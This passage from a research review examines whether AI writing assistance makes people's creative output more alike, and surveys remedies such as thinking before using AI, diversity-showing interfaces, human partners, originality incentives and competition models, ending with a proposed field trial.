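Ideas from AI made metaphors more alike in Dong and Yakura's experiment but had little effect on variety in the work by Nguyen and colleagues. The human-role study's result is closer to Dong and Yakura's. Drafts that people wrote from the model's plans scored about 0.35 for variety, while drafts in the all-human chains scored above 0.53.

Writers could ask for new suggestions in both the metaphor experiment and the main study by Nguyen and colleagues, so being able to ask for more can't explain the difference in results. In the two smaller experiments where Nguyen's participants received ideas only once, variety still stayed near or above that of people working alone.

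The choice of measure is also an unlikely explanation. Both teams measured distances between embeddings, though with different embedding models and formulas. Dong and Yakura's result held with another measure of meaning, and the people who sorted hypotheses for Nguyen and colleagues broadly agreed with the automatic scores.

The task may explain part of the difference in results. With the same procedure and model, AI ideas slightly increased the variety of hypotheses and slightly reduced the variety of stories. A hypothesis about the stars that starts from "cosmic dust" still needs a mechanism, whereas a metaphor is almost finished once the comparison is chosen. The effects are also small enough that chance could play a role. In the metaphor experiment, AI ideas reduced the average distance between native speakers' metaphors and the rest of the pool by about 6%, and samples of 50 works could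 easily miss a change of that size.

The explanation that best fits all the results is how much the AI had already written. Nguyen's participants saw phrases of three to five words and had to work out the rest. Dong and Yakura's participants saw complete metaphors, written in the first person for reuse, and Li's writers received a whole plan. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where stories also became more alike, the AI's ideas were three-sentence openings. In another setting of Nguyen and colleagues' study, the same model reduced variety when it supplied a full draft for editing.

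How finished the model's text is can't be the only factor, because the three-sentence plots that Wan and Kalman generated with ten personas did not detectably make stories more alike. The studies also used different models. A proper test would give one group of writers short phrases and another group finished text, with both expressing the same ideas from the same model. Until someone runs that test, asking for a few short phrases instead of a finished answer is an easy precaution.

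### Thinking first

A person can also delay using AI until they have some ideas of their own. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people listed arguments for a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some diseases. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas before they could use it.

Participants who thought first listed more ideas, had less in common with the AI's ideas, and felt more ownership of the result. But the diversity of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups, and the main results concern overlap with the AI rather than overlap between participants.

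Part of the benefit also follows from the study's design, because people who must write three ideas before seeing any AI text will naturally have lists that resemble the AI's less. The study measured overlap by counting shared words, so a reworded AI idea could count as original. The group that thought first also spent about 12 minutes on the task, compared with under 10 for the other group. Thinking first is still sensible, because it gives each person some ideas that did not come from a shared model, but how much it reduces convergence remains to be measured.

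Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026), based on work by Brian Uzzi, suggests that people can also keep the ideas human by asking the AI how to approach a problem instead of asking it for answers.

### Showing users what everyone else will get

In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built an interface that shows users the answers other people are likely to get. The software sends the user's prompt to a model 12 times, converts the answers to embeddings and plots them on a map, with a yellow zone where they cluster. Users can place their own draft on the map, then move a slider to request text further from the zone.

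The slider changes how the software picks words. A larger and a smaller model both score every possible next word, and the software calculates

new score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

where λ is the slider's setting. Words that the smaller model also favours lose the most. The software also penalizes phrases that recur in the 12 answers, and excludes words that the larger model considers very improbable. Without any of these safeguards, the subtraction produced incoherent text.

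The paper reports that the method increased semantic diversity by 85–167%, measured as the new texts' distance from the centre of the 12 common answers. The distance between the new texts, which matters more if many people use the tool, rose much less. For creative writing, it rose from 0.40 to 0.49, while the distance from the centre rose from 0.27 to 0.50. Texts also became somewhat less relevant to the prompt as λ increased.

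Sixteen people compared finished texts from the system with ordinary output. They rated the strongly steered texts as more useful (3.60 versus 3.10 out of 5) and more coherent (3.92 versus 3.48). The differences in originality ratings were not statistically significant. None of the participants wrote anything with the tool, so the test didn't measure whether seeing the map changes what people write.

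The map could even lead people toward common answers if they misread it. Before Khan and Wester explained the yellow zone, only four of the 16 understood that it marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A plain label such as "many users will get something like this" would be safer than a colour. The word-picking method also needs the scores for every possible word, which users of hosted models often cannot get. But any service could generate a dozen answers and show how many share an idea.

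### A human partner instead

People can also work with another person. The preregistered experiment *Creative or Uncreative Partner* compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. The partners listed unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, taking turns to respond first.

The human-AI pairs seemed more creative at first, mainly because the model wrote more. Their ideas were no more original or diverse than those of human pairs. People's own contributions were also less creative when their partner was the model, and the advantage of a human partner grew over time. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes another experiment, with 202 university students in Germany, in which pairs of people were more original than people who used ChatGPT.

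These experiments compare working with AI to working with a second person, who brings their own knowledge and habits, so the experiments don't show whether someone would do better with AI or alone. A second person also costs more than a chatbot. But a team that already has several people could, at little extra cost, discuss ideas in pairs first and bring in the model once each pair has chosen its own ideas.

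## Incentives for originality and effects over time

Rewarding people for differing from each other might make them less likely to copy a chatbot's answer, even if the model stays the same.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested incentives for originality in two preregistered trials. In the first, 200 people spent up to five minutes outlining a story without AI, then wrote it in 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each trial, half the participants wrote alone, and the other half had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini beside their text and had to use it at least once. The researchers promised half of each group a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality, which made four groups of 50 in the first trial and four of about 100 in the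 second.

### Results by measure

Jo and Raghavan measured how similar each text was to the others in its group, using seven embedding models. Four are general-purpose, two (Style-Embedding and STAR) are meant to capture style, and one (ByT5) reads text byte by byte. In the table, "reduction" is how much less similar AI users' texts were when offered the originality bonus than when offered the quality bonus. "Excess" is how much more similar AI users' texts were than those of people writing alone for the same bonus.

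| Embedding model | Stories, reduction | Pitches, reduction | Pitches, excess with quality bonus | Pitches, excess with originality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM | 0.023 | 0.082 | 0.117 | 0.030 |
| all-mpnet | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 | 0.007 | 0.096 | 0.106 | 0.034 |
| EmbeddingGemma | −0.013 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Style-Embedding | 0.153 | 0.128 | 0.202 | 0.186 |
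| STAR | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.052 |
| ByT5 | −0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

For pitches, the reduction was statistically significant on every measure except ByT5, and five measures of wording also showed a reduction. For stories, no measure showed a reduction that was significant at the 5% level, and two showed an increase.

Jo and Raghavan attribute the unclear story result to the smaller sample. There was also less sameness for the originality bonus to remove. Even with the quality bonus, AI users' finished stories kept only 32% of the excess similarity of the AI's first drafts (measured with all-MiniLM), compared with 68% for pitches. People seem to move away from the AI's draft on a longer, freer task without extra encouragement.

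AI users paid for originality still wrote pitches that were more alike than those of unassisted people on all seven measures, and the difference was statistically significant on four. The originality bonus offset 66–79% of the excess similarity seen with the quality bonus on the general-purpose measures, but only 8% and 28% on the two style measures. These percentages are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the 74% estimate from all-MiniLM extends 35 percentage points either way.

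*Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, an earlier abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site, reports a single trial and states without qualification that rewarding originality made the writing more diverse. If that was the story trial, the full paper's analysis, which accounts for each text appearing in many pairs, supports a weaker conclusion.

### How the writers used the AI

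The software saved each text every five seconds, along with the full conversation with the AI. Most AI users (91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial) asked for at least one full draft. The first drafts of pitches were almost equally similar to one another under both bonuses, so most of the difference in similarity between the bonuses arose later.

Jo and Raghavan measured the share of each final text that came word for word from the AI, excluding phrases the user had typed first. For pitches, they counted three-word sequences. The median share was 87% with the quality bonus and 67% with the originality bonus. People paid for originality still used the AI and put about as much effort into prompts as the others. In the story trial, they spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Most of the recovered variety therefore seems to have come from people's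 own edits.

Copying less of the AI's text may be only part of why the originality bonus reduced similarity. When Jo and Raghavan split pitch writers into those who kept more of the AI's text and those who kept less, the bonus reduced similarity by about the same amount in both halves (0.080 and 0.079, measured with all-MiniLM). Copying still varied widely within each half, so less copying could still explain the reduction. But people may also have changed something that a count of copied phrases misses, such as which customers they aimed the pitch at.

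Experience with AI did not help people avoid sameness. In both the story and pitch trials, heavier copying of the AI's text went with more similar texts, and those who kept more of it reported more experience of writing with AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, their experience averaged 1.84 in the story trial, compared with 1.26 for those who kept less. The averages in the pitch trial were 2.14 and 1.68. However, participants were not assigned their level of experience, and experienced users may have had other aims, such as finishing quickly.

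### The cost in quality and the limits of the comparison

GPT-6 Luna scored each text's technical quality from 2 to 8. Scores were modestly lower with the originality bonus, whether or not people used AI. Among AI users' pitches with the same score, those written with the bonus were still more varied at each score from 5 to 8, so poor writing does not explain the extra variety.

Quality scores were lower partly because the scoring guide gave pitches credit for including the camera's listed features, and a writer who wants to stand out may leave out some of them, such as battery life. The scores excluded originality and appeal, so the trials don't show whether readers would prefer the more varied texts.

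The originality and quality bonuses also came with different scenarios, so the effect of the reward alone is unknown. Story writers in the originality groups imagined a competition with thousands of entries, in which only the most original 2–25% would earn the larger bonuses. Those in the quality groups imagined a writing-class assignment in which everyone who met the standard would earn a bonus, and they were told that creativity would not count.

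No group received neutral instructions, so some of the gap may come from the quality bonus making texts more alike. Everyone received the same flat bonus ($1 for stories and $0.50 for pitches) because the researchers decided against making subjective judgments of quality. People learned this only after they had finished writing, so any effect came from the promise of a bonus and the instructions. An employer or teacher can't tell from these results whether to pay for originality, hold a contest or just ask for it.

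### When competition rewards difference

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, had already argued that competition should push AI users apart. (This is Manish Raghavan of MIT, who also worked on the two trials, not the Google executive who wrote about Gemini.) In his model, producers use AI to make competing products, and each earns less when others make the same thing:

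earnings = value of the product ÷ (number of producers who make it)^γ

The exponent γ sets the penalty for similarity. At 0 there is no penalty, at 1 the producers share the value equally, and at very high values only a unique product earns anything.

Suppose two producers can each make product A, worth 3, or product B, worth 2, and γ is 1. Without a rival, each would always make A. If both do so, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching to B. Now let each make A with probability p. Their expected earnings are

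from A: 3 × (1 − p/2)

from B: 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2) = 1 + p

Neither producer gains by changing when A and the alternative have equal expected earnings, which happens when each producer chooses A with probability p = 0.8. The two then make the same product 68% of the time instead of always. The best value of p for society is 0.6, which lowers the chance of a match to 52%. Producers choose A too often because each ignores the earnings it takes from the other.

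Raghavan proves that variety increases with the number of producers and with the penalty for similarity, but never exceeds the level that is best for society. The total benefit to society is always at least half the maximum possible.

These results depend on people being worse off when their work is similar. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. If a problem is just as useful when other teachers set similar ones, teachers have no reason to make theirs different. They do have a reason if some teachers publish their solutions, because students elsewhere can copy them. Raghavan also assumes that people who use the same AI can spread their answers more evenly but can't change which answers it ranks highest. People also need some idea of what their rivals are making, which writers working alone with a chatbot usually lack.

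Raghavan tested the theory by having six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer is worth less if another player gives it too. Software chose the best temperature for each model, and this rose as the number of players grew. When playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%, but Phi-3.5 did better against several rivals because its valid answers were more varied. Competition might therefore also reward developers for making models that differ from each other. However, no people took part in the test.

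Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets, but the evidence from real competitions is less reassuring. College applicants compete for places, yet their essays became more alike in meaning after ChatGPT's release. Scientists compete for publication and recognition, yet *AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study of more than 400,000 papers which found that, after ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers and the papers became more similar in content and style.

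Comparisons over time can't prove that AI caused either change. Both competitions also reward meeting the expectations of admissions officers or reviewers, so competitors may lose little by being similar to one another. These cases don't refute the model, but they show that competition isn't enough to reduce sameness unless it also rewards being different.

刘 adds that more people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI because they fear readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. This could reduce sameness without any formal reward, though avoiding a few telltale phrases may change only the wording.

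### After the AI is gone

If people pick up patterns from a model's output, the effect may continue after they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 university students for a week and tested them again after a month. This Liu is not the one who introduced diversity coverage. Nguyen and colleagues cite the version of the study published in a journal in 2026, *Creative Scar without Generative AI*.

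Each day, the students listed uses for an everyday object and proposed a solution to a product problem. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7. On days 2 through 6, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. On day 30, everyone listed uses for a sponge without AI. The table, based on the 2024 version, shows the average similarity of responses within each group.

| Day | Uses, never had ChatGPT | Uses, ChatGPT group | Product problem, never had ChatGPT | Product problem, ChatGPT group |
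|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no AI | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 7, no AI | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 30, no AI | 0.33 | 0.39 | no data | no data |

For the everyday objects, the gap in sameness between the groups averaged 0.13 while one group had ChatGPT. It was 0.03 the day after that group lost access and 0.06 on day 30. Most of the extra sameness therefore disappeared without ChatGPT, but some may have remained. The ChatGPT group's lead in creativity ratings also largely disappeared.

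Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenization persists, but their evidence is weak. They also measured the area that each group's responses covered on a map of meanings, which was the same for both groups on day 7 (0.22) and smaller for former ChatGPT users on day 30 (0.15 against 0.23). The apparent growth after day 7 could come from the change of object. They report a very small p-value for day 30 but describe no correction for each response appearing in many pairs, so the result may be less certain than it looks. De Rooij and Biskjaer's evidence of persistence is also preliminary.

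Even a small lasting effect would matter for testing remedies, because a method could make people's current stories more varied and still leave them with the same ideas for later ones. The originality bonus may be an example, since writers in both groups began with similar AI drafts and may have remembered them. Giving each person ideas from a different persona or model might work better over time, because people would remember different ideas. Nobody seems to have tested this, though researchers could do so cheaply by bringing participants back a week later for a similar task without AI.

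### Firms that learn from the same source

Sameness could also build up as people and organizations learn from each other's results. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated 100 firms over 400 rounds. Each firm made 48 yes-or-no decisions whose payoffs depended on one another. A firm first tried changing one decision, and learned from other firms only when no single change helped.

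When firms copied the best competitor they could observe, the population's diversity fell by 0.140 over the second stage of the simulation. When they chose from a shared catalogue of practices common among leading firms, and checked which one suited them, diversity fell by 0.060. The two arrangements differ in both the source of the practices and the checking, so the comparison can't show which difference did more to preserve diversity.

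The firms also needed that diversity later, because the catalogue could contain only practices that some of them already used. Halfway through some runs, Almirall and Tucci redrew all the payoffs to imitate a sudden change in the market. This roughly halved the advantage of diverse industries over uniform ones, but the diverse industries still finished ahead, even of uniform industries that had faced no change. Many practices in the catalogue became less useful after the change, but fewer than one in twelve lost support, so a practice's popularity was a poor guide to whether it still worked.

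The simulation uses generative AI only as an illustration, so its figures can't be used to predict what a chatbot will do to an industry. It is relevant to remedies because even the better arrangement used up diversity, only more slowly. A test in a single session would record the improvement but miss the continuing decline and any benefit that variety brings only when conditions change.

### The missing field trial

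No long-term field trial of a remedy appears to exist. The two incentive trials each lasted a single session, and Jo and Raghavan leave open whether people might learn with practice to use AI more personally. Liu and colleagues followed people for a month but didn't test a remedy.

A field trial could randomly assign teams, such as newsrooms or design departments, to work for several months with an ordinary AI tool, with the same tool plus a remedy for sameness, or without AI. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues read and imitate each other's work. Researchers would compare the work of different teams every few weeks and occasionally give everyone a task without AI, while outside raters judged quality. The trial would need many teams, since a large number of documents from a few teams would not be enough.
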